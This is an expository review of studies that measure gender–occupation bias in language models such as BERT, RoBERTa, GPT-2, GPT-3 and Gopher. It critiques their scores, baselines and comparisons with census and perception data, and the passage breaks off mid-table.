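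Whether dividing by the prior is an improvement depends on what is being measured. In *Stereotype and Skew*, de Vassimon Manela, Errington and colleagues (2021) argue that a classifier that assigned male pronouns to every profession would be strongly skewed towards men but would not be stereotyping. When they divided by the prior to reduce skew, skew fell but stereotyping got worse. Dividing by the prior is right for measuring how much the word "doctor" changes BERT's pronoun probabilities, but not for measuring how often BERT will call a doctor "he", which depends on the raw probability.

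Kurita and colleagues compared their log-probability score with WEAT on five associations known from psychology, such as men with careers and women with family. In BERT, WEAT detected none of them at the 1% significance level, while their score detected all five. They then took the 1,000 best-paid entries in a list of public employees in Montgomery County, Maryland, and found that 88.5% of the job titles leaned male.

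That figure is weaker evidence about jobs than it appears, because 80.0% of adjectives for positive traits and 78.9% of those for negative traits also leaned male in the same kind of sentence. Much of the lean therefore has little to do with occupations. Dividing by the prior did not remove it, so a score of zero is not a safe neutral point.

### Ten models and four sets of official figures

Touileb and colleagues returned to raw probabilities and compared them with official figures on a much larger scale. They collected the gender make-up of 235 occupations in France, 415 in Norway, 325 in the United Kingdom and 314 in the United States. They call all of these figures census data, though the American ones come from the Current Population Survey.

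They combined each occupation with 28 gendered words or phrases, such as "she", "the uncle" and "the sisters", and with six phrases that mean having a job, in the past, present and future tense. This gave 12,726 test sentences for France, 48,984 for the United States, 50,700 for the United Kingdom and 69,720 for Norway. They tested four English models, four Norwegian and two French. The English models were the base and large sizes of BERT and of RoBERTa, a BERT variant trained for longer on much more text.

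For every sentence they hid the gendered word and recorded its probability. They averaged these probabilities over the words for each gender and over the sentences about an occupation, which gave the model's split between women and men for that job. Two scores summarise the splits:

- The normative score is the percentage of occupations for which the model's split is roughly even, with each gender between 45% and 55%.
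- The descriptive score is the percentage of occupations that the model puts in the right category according to the official figures. The categories are female-dominated (more than 55% women), male-dominated (more than 55% men) and balanced.

The five invented jobs from the first section, with workforce shares of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10%, show how the scores behave. Model A predicted a female majority in every job but ranked the jobs correctly, model B assigned each job entirely to its majority gender, and model C split every job evenly between men and women.

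| Model | Normative score | Descriptive score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 |
| B | 20 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 20 |
| Exact copy of the workforce | 20 | 100 |
| "Female" for every job | 0 | 40 |

No model can get full marks on both scores unless every job in the list is balanced. The descriptive score also cannot distinguish model B from the exact copy, because it puts jobs that are 56% female and 100% female in the same category. It therefore does not measure exaggeration, which is often what people worry about.

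The table below gives the results and splits the descriptive score by the kind of job the model got right. All numbers are percentages of the whole list of occupations, so the last three columns add up to the descriptive score, apart from rounding.

| Model | Normative | Descriptive | Female-dominated | Balanced | Male-dominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, US | 17.25 | 43.29 | 39.93 | 2.39 | 0.95 |
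| BERT-large, US | 12.46 | 48.88 | 40.09 | 1.75 | 7.02 |
| RoBERTa-base, US | 0.15 | 42.81 | 42.81 | 0 | 0 |
| RoBERTa-large, US | 0.31 | 42.81 | 42.81 | 0 | 0 |
| BERT-base, UK | 18.05 | 35.33 | 33.02 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| BERT-large, UK | 13.73 | 40.43 | 31.63 | 1.23 | 7.56 |
| RoBERTa-base, UK | 0.15 | 34.56 | 34.56 | 0 | 0 |
| RoBERTa-large, UK | 0 | 34.56 | 34.56 | 0 | 0 |
| NorBERT, Norway | 16.23 | 39.31 | 22.34 | 1.46 | 15.50 |
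| NorBERT2, Norway | 3.17 | 34.67 | 33.57 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| NB-BERT-base, Norway | 18.55 | 36.50 | 23.68 | 1.46 | 11.35 |
| NB-BERT-large, Norway | 11.35 | 40.90 | 33.82 | 0.12 | 6.95 |
| CamemBERT, France | 10.46 | 34.10 | 0 | 0 | 34.10 |
| BARThez, France | 6.45 | 37.08 | 0 | 0 | 37.08 |

Touileb and colleagues conclude that the models do badly by the normative standard and that most of them reflect the real distribution "to a certain extent". They also point out that the models did worst on balanced occupations. BERT-base, for example, gave an even split to 17.25% of the American occupations, but only about one in seven of those were balanced in reality. The same team's earlier paper, *Occupational Biases in Norwegian and Multilingual Language Models* (Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal, 2022), found that none of the four Norwegian and two multilingual models it studied represented the balanced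 occupations correctly, and that a small change to a template could change a model's behaviour.

### A model that always answers "female"

RoBERTa ranks second to BERT on the American data, with 42.81%. That score comes entirely from female-dominated jobs, since RoBERTa got none of the balanced or male-dominated ones right.

A program that ignored the job and always answered "female" would produce exactly this pattern. The pattern is clearest in the British results for RoBERTa-large. Its normative score is zero, so every job came out clearly female or clearly male, and since no male-dominated job came out male, every male-dominated job came out female. The base and large models also have identical descriptive scores within each country, which would be unlikely if either distinguished between jobs. The 42.81% is then the proportion of occupations on the American list that are female-dominated,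 and does not measure what RoBERTa has learned about the labour market.

A constant-answer baseline, the score of a program that gives the same answer for every job, would have made this obvious. Against this baseline, BERT-base does hardly better than RoBERTa, with a lead of 0.48 points in the United States and 0.77 in the United Kingdom, or two or three occupations at most. BERT-large is about six points ahead in both countries, or roughly 19 occupations. That lead is real, but BERT-large is much more accurate on female-dominated jobs. It correctly classified about 94% of them in the American list, but only about 15% of the male-dominated ones if a tenth of the list is balanced, which is a plausible assumption.

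Answering "male" every time might do even better. In the United Kingdom, 65.44% of the occupations are male-dominated or balanced, so a constant "male" would beat BERT-large's 40.43% unless more than a quarter of the occupations were balanced. In the United States, BERT-large does better only if at least 27 of the 314 occupations are balanced. There are likely that many, because Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020), in *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, selected 20 American occupations in the much narrower band between 48.5% and 53.3% women.

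The baseline also accounts for an apparent difference between countries. The English models have higher descriptive scores on American data than on British data, by 8.0 points for BERT-base, 8.5 for BERT-large and 8.3 for RoBERTa, because the American list has more female-dominated jobs. RoBERTa appears to give the same answer in both countries, so a rise of this size doesn't show that a model reflects the American labour market more accurately.

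RoBERTa's female lean is unexpected, because de Vassimon Manela and colleagues found that most models of this type lean towards male pronouns. The missing prior may be one cause. If RoBERTa generally assigns higher probability to phrases like "the ladies" or "the mother" in these sentences, that alone could push every job past 55% female. The English word list is also slightly uneven, with 15 female words and 13 male ones, because "lady" and "ladies" have no male partners, although averaging within each gender should correct for most of this.

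If a general preference is the cause, RoBERTa may still rank the jobs well, as model A does. This would show up in a correlation with the workforce shares but not in the three categories. Another remedy is to average the percentages correct for the three categories, so that a model that gives the same answer for every job scores 33%. Assuming a tenth of the list is balanced, BERT-large would score about 42%.

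The Norwegian results look better in this light than their totals suggest. NB-BERT-large has the highest descriptive score of the four, but mostly because it was right about female-dominated jobs. NorBERT scored 1.6 points lower but was right about many more male-dominated jobs, so its result seems to be stronger evidence that a model distinguishes women's jobs from men's.

### When the job title gives the answer away

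The two French models, CamemBERT and BARThez, show the opposite pattern, with all their correct answers among the male-dominated jobs. A program that always answers "male" would get every one of those jobs right, so neither model did better than that. Both models did vary their answers, but CamemBERT put about a tenth of the occupations in the balanced range, and none of them belonged there.

French grammar makes these results hard to interpret. Many French job titles have a masculine and a feminine form, and Touileb and colleagues matched the title to the hidden word. A female nurse is an *infirmière* and a male nurse an *infirmier*, so a model can use the grammar of "[blank] est infirmière" to predict a feminine word, without any information about nursing. The test therefore compares the model's confidence on two sentences that each already indicate the gender of the missing word.

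Bartl and colleagues had this problem in German, and it is easier to see in their design. They chose three groups of 20 occupations from the American workforce figures for 2019: the most female (88.3–98.7% women), the most male (0.7–3.3% women) and a balanced group. They put the jobs into five templates with 18 gendered words and calculated the association with each word using Kurita and colleagues' method. Then they translated everything into German. "My mother, the firefighter" became *Meine Mutter, die Feuerwehrfrau*, a job title that ends in the German word for "woman".

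The table gives the average associations. The gap is the female figure minus the male one.

| Occupations | English, female words | English, male words | English gap | German, female words | German, male words | German gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female-dominated | 0.50 | −0.68 | 1.18 | 2.05 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Balanced | −0.35 | 0.05 | −0.40 | 2.14 | 1.36 | 0.78 |
| Male-dominated | −0.83 | 0.16 | −0.99 | 2.14 | 1.46 | 0.68 |

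In English, the gap falls steadily from the female-dominated jobs to the male-dominated ones. Giving the same answer for every job could not produce that trend, so it is better evidence that BERT's associations follow the workforce than any of the descriptive scores. The balanced jobs lean male, which Bartl and colleagues attribute to stereotypes, since the makeup of the workforce does not explain it. Some of that lean may be the general male lean that Kurita and colleagues found even for adjectives.

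In German, the gap is nearly the same for all three groups of jobs. Showing the model the job title makes female words about eight times as probable and male words about four times as probable in each group. Bartl and colleagues concluded that the German scores do not capture social gender bias and that the method does not carry over to languages that mark gender as German does.

The same grammar seems to push the German scores towards women and the French ones towards men. The prior may explain the difference. Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 0.65 next to a masculine title and "she" 0.45 next to a feminine one, with priors of 0.40 and 0.10. The raw probabilities favour men, 59% to 41%. Dividing each probability by its prior and taking the natural log gives associations of 0.49 for "he" and 1.50 for "she", so the job now leans female, though neither result measures who does the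 work.

The form of a job title can strongly affect how a language model genders it. In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) trained a BERT model from scratch on 508 Dutch books and located a gender direction among its word vectors. They then checked which side of it a job title fell on when the sentence was explicitly about a woman. For jobs mostly held by men, the title fell on the female side 83% of the time if it had a feminine ending, as in *directrice*, but only 9% of the time if it was neutral, as in *directeur*. The word "woman" at the start of the sentence had little effect. Klein and colleagues caution that they cannot fully separate the effect of the ending from that of stereotypes in the books, but a gap of 74 points makes a workforce comparison that mixes the two kinds of title hard to justify.

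Some French titles, such as *dentiste* and *secrétaire*, have only one form. Restricting the test to them would remove the clue, but the list would be much shorter. *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages* (García-Sardiña, Fabregat and colleagues, 2025) studies the clue itself. It lists occupations in both masculine and feminine forms in four languages and checks whether the form affects how automatic systems rank matching jobs. All the models tested showed some gender bias. This test needs no labour statistics, because the two forms of a title name the same job and should be treated the same.

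### Should a model match the workforce?

Better baselines and cleaner sentences would not settle the disagreement about what the models' answers should be. Touileb and colleagues argue that most research judges models only against equality, although a realistic description of society includes gender disparities. They think national statistics can serve as "a reliable ground truth" for a model's predictions. They also keep the equality standard and report both scores, because each provides different information.

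The case for real base rates is clearest in medicine. *Hurtful Words* (2020), a study of models trained on clinical notes, used the log-probability score to measure how strongly the models associated diseases with women or men. It warns that many conditions are not equally common in both, so a significant score does not necessarily mean the model has an unintended bias. A model that associated breast cancer equally with men and women, for example, would be a worse medical model. The researchers looked up how common the diseases were before interpreting the scores.

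A doctor may need to know how common a disease is among women, but an employer judging one applicant has no good reason to consider the share of women among engineers. Bartl and colleagues make this point about hiring software. If a model associates engineering with men, it may rank a woman below an equally qualified man, whether or not the association matches the real workforce.

Advocates of equal shares go further and see a match with the workforce as part of the problem. *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (2025) found more bias in how models handle occupations with very unequal workforces, and describes this as imitation of real-world disparities that needs correcting. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024), a survey of metrics, describes one approach that counts a model as unbiased if it mentions different social groups equally often. Model C would be unbiased by that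 standard, regardless of the census figures.

*Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) compares models with both the American workforce and an equal gender split, and says that both can be considered fair. Even if both are, a model that gets closer to one will usually move away from the other, so someone still has to decide which error to reduce.

Other researchers compare models with the workforce without requiring them to match it. Gadhia and colleagues do this, as do van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) in *Generating the Modal Worker*. They treat the American figures as a descriptive baseline and not a normative ideal, because a model that reproduced them exactly could make existing inequalities look natural. They are also wary of models that make unequal jobs look more balanced than they are, since this "surface fairness" can hide deeper disparities.

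They instead describe how a model departs from the workforce by fitting a line that predicts the model's share of a group from the workforce share. The line's height shows whether the model over- or under-represents the group in general, and its slope shows whether the model exaggerates or flattens the differences between jobs. A model like RoBERTa would have a high, flat line, showing that it over-represents the group and flattens the differences between jobs, rather than a second-place ranking. Advocates of equal shares and advocates of the census could both use this description, even though they would prefer different lines. However, the description alone does not determine which of two models is less biased.

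It is also unclear which country's workforce to use for comparison. English is used in many labour markets, and Touileb and colleagues acknowledge that British and American figures may be a skewed standard for models trained on English from everywhere. Gadhia and colleagues have a similar reservation about their American baseline. Some countries may have no suitable figures, which is one reason why Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, surveyed people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States instead.

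## GPT-2 job completions against the US workforce

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, continues a sentence from its opening words, whereas BERT fills a gap in a finished one. In *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-2 the openings of sentences about men and women and counted the jobs it returned. They used the smallest version of the model because it was the most used, with 526,000 downloads in May 2021 from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They left every setting at its default for the same reason.

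### 396,000 sentences about people at work

The researchers had GPT-2 complete "The woman works as a" and "The man works as a" 7,000 times each. They then added a word for ethnicity, religion, sexuality or political affiliation, as in "The Hispanic woman works as a", and collected 7,000 completions for every combination. This gave 28 prefixes and 196,000 sentences. They also took 200 popular first names from five parts of the world and had GPT-2 complete "[name] works as a" 1,000 times for each, which gave another 200,000 sentences.

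A program for recognising job titles then searched the sentences and found none in 10.6% of those with identity words and 19.6% of those with names. The researchers merged near-duplicates such as "nurse" and "nurse practitioner" but kept "waiter" and "waitress" separate, and they counted a sentence twice if it gave someone two jobs. They deleted 2,000 sentences in which the program had labelled the first name Princess as an occupation. Finally, they dropped any job that appeared in fewer than 0.25% of completions, which left about 80% of the sample.

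GPT-2 gave women a narrower range of jobs than men.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs that account for half of the completions | 8 | 16 |
| Jobs that account for 90% of the completions | 43 | 66 |
| Share of the five commonest jobs, GPT-2 | 41% | 24% |
| Share of the five commonest jobs, US workforce | 17% | 14% |

In GPT-2's completions, the most common jobs were waitress (14%) and nurse (11%) for women, and security guard (8%) and manager (5%) for men. Part of the gap between GPT-2 and the workforce arises because an everyday word like "teacher" covers several rows of the official table. Kirk and colleagues report that the excess for women remains when they compare the same categories.

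A smaller run in the study's appendix is harder to reconcile with these figures. With 1,000 sentences per gender at the same default settings, the five most common jobs made up only 20.5% of the total for women and 17.3% for men. Reaching 95% of the total took 97 different jobs for women and 82 for men. Chance can't explain a fall from 41% to 20.5% in samples of this size, so the researchers probably counted differently in the two runs. XLNet, the second most downloaded model, provides some independent support for the direction of the main result. Six jobs made up half of its completions for women and nine for men, although it left many sentences blank.

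### Where intersections mattered

To see what the added words changed, the researchers fitted 262 logistic regressions, each of which used the gender, the added word and the combination of the two to predict whether GPT-2 would return a particular job. If the combination matters, the jobs for a Hispanic woman cannot be predicted from the separate effects of "Hispanic" and "woman" alone.

Gender mattered most. It was a significant predictor in 59 to 71% of the regressions, depending on the kind of word added, and it raised the explained variation by 3.3 percentage points on average. Combinations of gender with the added word were significant in a little under a third of the regressions and added only 0.4 points. They were significant more often for Hispanic women (38% of the regressions) and Black women (36%) than for white women (16%).

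Naming a religion in the prompt changed which jobs GPT-2 assigned. It gave "monk" as the job for 4% of Buddhist men. Kirk and colleagues calculated that, for the same share to hold in the United States, each of the country's roughly 1,000 Buddhist centres would need more than 70 monks. They suggest that part of the excess has a benign explanation, since a writer who calls someone "a Buddhist man" is often writing about religion.

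First names had much less effect. In all five regions, writer, consultant and journalist were among the five most common jobs for both women's and men's names. A test that starts with "The woman" may therefore overstate how much GPT-2 would stereotype a named person, the more realistic case for software that reads job applications.

### How closely the shares followed the workforce

Kirk and colleagues could check only gender and ethnicity against official figures. They matched 44 of the 50 jobs GPT-2 mentioned most to jobs in the 2019 US data. They excluded "clerk" because it fitted 25 official jobs, and "prostitute" because the data had no entry for it.

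They then calculated the percentage of women in each job and used Kendall's tau to compare the resulting order of jobs with the order in the workforce. Kendall's tau is the proportion of job pairs that both lists put in the same order, minus the proportion they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.628, so about 81% of the pairs agreed.

The mean squared error was 0.0238, which the study calls low. Its square root is about 0.15, so a typical miss was about 15 percentage points. The table gives the same calculation for each ethnic group.

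| Group | Share of the workforce | Typical error (points) | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 47.0% | 15 | 0.63 |
| White women | 36.5% | 13 | 0.66 |
| Hispanic women | 8.3% | 7 | 0.52 |
| Black women | 5.8% | 4 | 0.50 |
| Asian women | 3.1% | 2 | 0.43 |

Kirk and colleagues concluded from the prediction errors that GPT-2 was especially accurate for Asian and Black workers. Ranking the four ethnic groups by tau gives exactly the opposite order. A group that makes up 3% of the workforce has a small share of almost every job, so the prediction errors for that group can hardly be large. The workforce figures used for comparison are also partly estimates, because the researchers had no data on gender and ethnicity together and assumed that women's share of a job was the same in every ethnic group.

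GPT-2's completions showed less gender segregation between jobs than exists in the US workforce. In jobs with fewer than 25% women, GPT-2 overstated the share of women by 8.7 points on average, and in jobs with more than 75% women, it understated the share by 6.5 points. The researchers suggest that people write more about exceptions, such as male secretaries, than about typical cases. This may be true, but noise alone would produce some of the pattern. If 3% of carpenters are women, for example, an estimate can be at most 3 points too low but up to 97 points too high.

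### A job for a woman, or a gender for a nurse

GPT-2 assigned nursing jobs to 11% of women, while about 4% of American women workers are nurses, which looks like an exaggerated stereotype. Yet women made up a smaller share of GPT-2's nurses than of nurses in the US workforce, which looks like a correction of the same stereotype. Both can be true because GPT-2 also assigned nursing jobs to too many men.

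The two results answer different questions. One is the probability of a job given a gender, P(nurse | woman), which GPT-2's completions supply directly. The other is the probability of a gender given a job, P(woman | nurse), which is what a workforce share measures. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(woman | nurse) = P(nurse | woman) × P(woman) / P(nurse)

P(woman) is the base rate, the proportion of women among all the people the model writes about. P(nurse) is the proportion of nurses among women and men together.

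A hypothetical model that outputs only two jobs assigns "nurse" to 10% of women and 1% of men, and "driver" to everyone else.

| | Nurse | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| Share of women with this job | 10% | 90% |
| Share of men with this job | 1% | 99% |
| Women among its workers, if half of all people are women | 91% | 48% |
| Women among its workers, if one in five people is a woman | 71% | 19% |

The first two rows show little difference between the jobs the model assigns to women and men, since moving nine in every hundred women from nursing to driving would remove it. In the third row, nursing is 91% female for the same model, and the neutrality score, which averages the gap between the gender shares, is 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. These results are compatible because a rare job can be almost entirely female while accounting for only a small share of women's jobs.

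The last row shows the effect of the base rate. If the model writes mostly about men, the percentage of women falls in both jobs, even though the model gives each job to the same share of women and the same share of men as before.

Kirk and colleagues' comparison with the workforce does not measure how often GPT-2 assumes that an unspecified worker is a man. They prompted the model with equal numbers of women and men, then weighted the results by the official shares of 47% women and 53% men. This is a sensible way to compare occupations, but a model with a strong male default could have had the same tau and the same errors.

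Kurita and colleagues' score for BERT has a similar limitation, because it divides the probability of "he" next to a job by the prior probability of "he". To the extent that BERT's probabilities are consistent with one another, this ratio equals P(job | he) / P(job) by Bayes' rule, so the score measures which jobs go with "he" and which with "she".

### The average score for GPT-3, Megatron-Turing and Gopher

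*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2, tested which gender the models associated with a given job. It used the prefix "The {occupation} was a" with 388 occupations and compared the probabilities of male and female words. Male words were more likely for 83% of the occupations, including banker, legislator and sheriff. Female words were more likely for occupations such as midwife, nurse and receptionist.

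The average occupation score was the mean of log(P(female) / P(male)) over all jobs. A score of zero means male and female words were equally likely on average, and a negative score means male words were more likely. GPT-3 scored −1.11. If the logarithms are natural, male words were typically about three times as likely as female ones. The score fell to −2.14 with the prompt "The competent {occupation} was a", which makes male words more than eight times as likely on the same assumption. With "incompetent" instead, it was −1.15, almost the same as without an adjective.

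Microsoft and NVIDIA repeated the test on their Megatron-Turing NLG. In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) reported that 78% of 323 occupations leaned male and that the average score was −0.77. They warned that their occupation list and templates differed from those used for GPT-3, so the apparent improvement on GPT-3 may not reflect a less biased model. They concluded only that their model was not particularly more or less biased than similar ones.

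Tests of DeepMind's Gopher showed that the warning was justified. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) measured gender bias across 76 occupations in models from 44 million to 280 billion parameters. The measured bias was substantially lower when the test used only the words "male" and "female" than when it used a longer list that included "wife", "gentleman" and "girlfriend". Bias fell slightly as the models grew when the template used "was", but not when it used "is", and the researchers found no consistent effect of size.

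*Scaling Language Models* also used a different formula. Like the neutrality score, it averages absolute values, so opposite leans do not cancel out. In Gopher, 34.2% of the occupations leaned female, by 0.52 on average, and the rest leaned male, by 0.74 on average. GPT-3's formula would give a score of about −0.31 for these results, while Gopher's gives 0.66.

*Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?* (2022) found that bias did increase with size in RoBERTa and Google's T5. Its score, which first divided by the model's general preference for "he" or "she", was positive only when the model preferred the pronoun that matched a job's stereotype. The two findings are compatible because a lean towards men in every job would count as bias in Gopher's score but largely cancel out in this one.

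Neither way of averaging can tell a male default from occupational stereotyping. Each job's score is the sum of a general lean, which is the same for every job, and whatever the job itself adds. Here are three made-up models, with log ratios for four jobs:

| Job | Default only | Default and stereotypes | Stereotypes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | −1.11 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Receptionist | −1.11 | 0.50 | 1.11 |
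| Carpenter | −1.11 | −2.50 | −1.11 |
| Sheriff | −1.11 | −3.44 | −1.11 |
| Average with signs (GPT-3) | −1.11 | −1.11 | 0 |
| Average without signs (Gopher) | 1.11 | 1.86 | 1.11 |

GPT-3's formula gives the first two models the same score, although the first doesn't distinguish between nurses and sheriffs. Gopher's formula gives the same score to the first and third models, which are alike only in the size of their leans.

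As with skew, the result depends on the list of occupations, because even a model that matched the workforce exactly would have a negative average on a list of mostly male jobs. Fitting a line to the scores and the workforce shares, as van der Linden and colleagues did, would separate a male default, which shifts the whole line, from stereotyping, which makes it steeper.

On the American list that Touileb and colleagues used, women held more than 55% of the jobs in about 43% of occupations, so a model that copied the workforce exactly would lean male in at most 57% of them. The comparison is rough, but if GPT-3's occupations were at all similar, it leaned male in too many of them (83%) to be merely reflecting the labour market, most likely because it defaults to male. Gopher's result for teachers also suggests a male default, since its score was within 0.1 of zero although about three quarters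 of American education workers are women.

All these models are now of historical interest. In 2024, *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* still found a positive correlation between newer models' pronoun choices and the gender makeup of the American workforce. But several recent models no longer default to male when they write stories, and lean female instead.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 also does not include the average occupation score. It covers political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a general test of social stereotypes, but has no separate section on gender and occupation.

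## Ambiguous pronouns: workforce figures or popular belief

The scores for GPT-2 and GPT-3 came from words the models produced, whereas pronoun-resolution tests measure how a system interprets a sentence someone else wrote. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) gives two sentences that begin "The paramedic performed CPR on the passenger even though she". "She" must be the paramedic in the one that ends "knew it was too late", and the passenger in the one that ends "was already dead". Replacing "she" with "he" changes neither answer, so a system that gives different answers for "he" and "she" in the same sentence has used gender as a clue to who does the job.

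### Labour statistics as a yardstick and as a label

Rudinger and colleagues wrote two such templates for each of 60 occupations, which gave 720 sentences, and called the set Winogender. Crowdworkers chose the intended answer in 94.9% of their judgements. The researchers tested three systems of the time. For each occupation, they took the percentage of female pronouns that a system linked to the worker and subtracted the percentage of male pronouns. They correlated the results with workforce shares for 2015 and with counts of how often each noun refers to a woman in a large collection of web news, a resource that all three systems use.

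| System | Sentence pairs with different answers for "he" and "she" | Correlation with workforce shares | Correlation with news text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 68% | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Statistical | 28% | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Neural | 13% | 0.31 | 0.35 |

A system that got every sentence right would score zero for every occupation. A correlation between the scores and workforce figures is therefore a sign of bias here, whereas Caliskan and colleagues took their correlation of 0.90 as a sign that word vectors contain facts. The correlation doesn't measure how much bias there is, since it is the same for the statistical and neural systems even though the neural one changed its answer half as often.

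All three systems' answers matched the gender proportions in the news text more closely than those in the workforce. Women were 38.5% of managers but only about 5% of the managers mentioned in the text, and none of the systems treated any manager as a woman. Rudinger and colleagues point out that a system has to pick one person or the other, so a moderate imbalance in the statistics can produce answers that all go the same way.

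*WinoPron* (2024) criticises the analysis for treating different grammatical forms of a pronoun, such as "she" and "her", as equivalent. Some forms are harder for the systems, so a wrong answer may mean that a system is bad at the task rather than that it links the job with a gender.

In another paper called *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) used US workforce figures for 2017 to label jobs by the gender of most people who do them. Each sentence in their benchmark, WinoBias, mentions two of 40 occupations, as in "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients". A sentence is pro-stereotypical if the pronoun's gender matches that of most workers in the job it refers to, and anti-stereotypical otherwise. Averaged over three systems, accuracy was 21.1 points higher on the pro-stereotypical sentences, as measured by F1, a score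 that penalises both missed and false links.

On the harder type of sentence, the neural system scored 76.0 on pro-stereotypical examples and 49.4 on anti-stereotypical ones. The gap nearly disappeared after the researchers removed names, replaced the system's word vectors with debiased ones and added training text with the genders swapped. It then scored 63.9 and 62.8. Its average barely changed, so relying on the stereotype had raised its score on one half of the test about as much as it lowered it on the other.

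The labels reduce each occupation's share of women to one of two categories, so salespeople (48% women) count as a male job and editors (52%) as a female one. Accountants (61%) are labelled stereotypically female, although nobody was asked how they picture an accountant. If most people picture a man, a model that shares the stereotype will do better on the sentences labelled anti-stereotypical, and its measured bias will fall.

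### Sentences with no right answer

Kotek, Dockum and Sun wrote new sentences for *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* because they suspected that newer models had been trained on WinoBias. They also chose occupations using people's ratings of how male or female each one is, instead of labour statistics, because they expected models trained on people's writing to reflect people's beliefs.

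In "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", "she" could refer to either person. Kotek, Dockum and Sun wrote 15 sentences like this, each pairing a job that people rate as male with one they rate as female. The other pairs included pilot and flight attendant, carpenter and interior decorator, and farmer and housekeeper. The researchers swapped the jobs and the pronouns to get four versions of each sentence, then gave all 60 to four models three times. They do not name the models, which all came out in 2023.

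The four versions rule out some explanations that don't involve gender. A model might always pick the subject of the sentence, or always pick the nurse because the call sounds like a junior colleague's apology, but neither tendency would make its answer depend on the pronoun.

With "she", the models chose the female-rated job 6.8 times as often as the male-rated one, and with "he", they chose the male-rated job 3.4 times as often as the female-rated one. Kotek, Dockum and Sun conclude that the models confine women to stereotyped jobs more than they confine men. However, a general preference for the female-rated job could produce the same asymmetry. If the pronoun shifts the odds by a factor of 4.8 in either direction, and the models favour jobs like nurse by a factor of 1.4 whatever the pronoun, the ratios would be 4.8 × 1.4 = 6.7 for "she" and 4.8 / 1.4 = 3.4 for "he". That preference might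 come from the situations in the sentences, many of which involve a senior and a junior colleague.

The models could handle the grammar. When the sentences named the two people, as in "Mary, the doctor", the models correctly matched the pronoun to the name in 97 to 99% of cases, even when this went against the stereotype. They were also fairly consistent, making the same choice on all three attempts 90% of the time.

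The models mentioned the ambiguity unprompted in only 5% of answers. When asked whether the pronoun could mean the other person, three models mostly agreed that it could, while the fourth denied it 72% of the time. The explanations were poor evidence of how the models had decided. Between 5 and 15% openly relied on gender, for instance by calling the nurse the only female person in the sentence. More than 20% appealed to grammar, which cannot settle what the pronoun refers to in these sentences. One model assigned "he" to the professor and "she" to the teaching assistant in otherwise identical sentences, and justified both choices by saying that the pronoun refers to the closest noun.

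### Ratings against workforce shares

Kotek, Dockum and Sun then compared how often the models chose each job to both the ratings and US workforce figures. They used Kendall's tau, the pairwise measure of rank agreement that Kirk and colleagues applied to GPT-2.

| Pronoun | Tau with human ratings | Tau with workforce shares |
|---|---|---|
| "he" | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| "she" | 0.49 | 0.46 |

Thirty jobs make 435 pairs. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.67 means that about 84% of the pairs agree, and 0.50 means that 75% do. The difference for "he" is about 37 pairs, while for "she" it is about seven, too few to support any conclusion. All four values differ significantly from zero, but the study reports no test of whether 0.67 differs from 0.50. The 30 jobs also provide less information than 30 independent ones would, because they come in 15 fixed pairs, so that choosing the doctor, for example,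 always means rejecting the nurse.

The selection of jobs probably also favored the ratings over the workforce figures. A model that always gives "he" to the male-rated job would make no distinctions within the two groups of 15, yet its tau with the ratings, corrected for ties, would be 0.72. If two of the male-rated jobs employed a larger share of women than every female-rated job, its tau with the workforce figures would be 0.53. The gap in the table could therefore come from a few jobs on which beliefs and statistics disagree. That would still be evidence that the models follow beliefs, but the selection left out jobs that people rate as neutral and that mostly women do, which could have counted as evidence against it.

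A workforce share also doesn't determine how often a model should choose a job in this task. According to the WinoBias table, 90% of nurses and 38% of physicians are women. If the nurse and the physician are equally likely to be late, the probability that "she" is the nurse is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.38), or 70%. With a cashier (73% women) in place of the physician, it falls to 55%. A model that always gives the more likely answer would choose the nurse 100% of the time in both sentences. None of these figures is the 90% that Kotek, Dockum and Sun treat as a match with the workforce in their plots.

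### Five models closer to official statistics

A year later, Tetiana Bas came to the opposite conclusion in *Assessing Gender Bias in LLMs*. She tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o, and found all of them closer to official statistics than to human perceptions or equal shares. GPT-4o was the closest to people's perceptions. Nearly all the models were slightly closer to the perceptions of male respondents than to those of female respondents.

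Bas gave each model a sentence about one worker, such as "Accountant maintains financial records and prepares budgets", and told it to answer "male" or "female". She calculated a gender split for the job from the probabilities of the two answers. A workforce share is also a gender split for one job, so the official figures are a more natural comparison here than when a model chooses between a doctor and a nurse. The instruction also resembles a factual question, so a model may draw on what it has learned about the labour market.

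Bas's two comparisons used different lists of jobs, with 404 entries for the ratings and 316 for the statistics, so some of the difference between their results may come from the lists. The ratings, which Kotek, Dockum and Sun also used, were published in 2003, and Bas acknowledges that perceptions may have changed since.

The choice of distance measure matters even more. If a model gives a job a female share of p and the reference gives it q, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

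p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

It grows quickly when a model is confident and the reference is not. Tau takes account only of the order of the jobs. In this invented example, the same four answers support both conclusions:

| | Workforce share | People's belief | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
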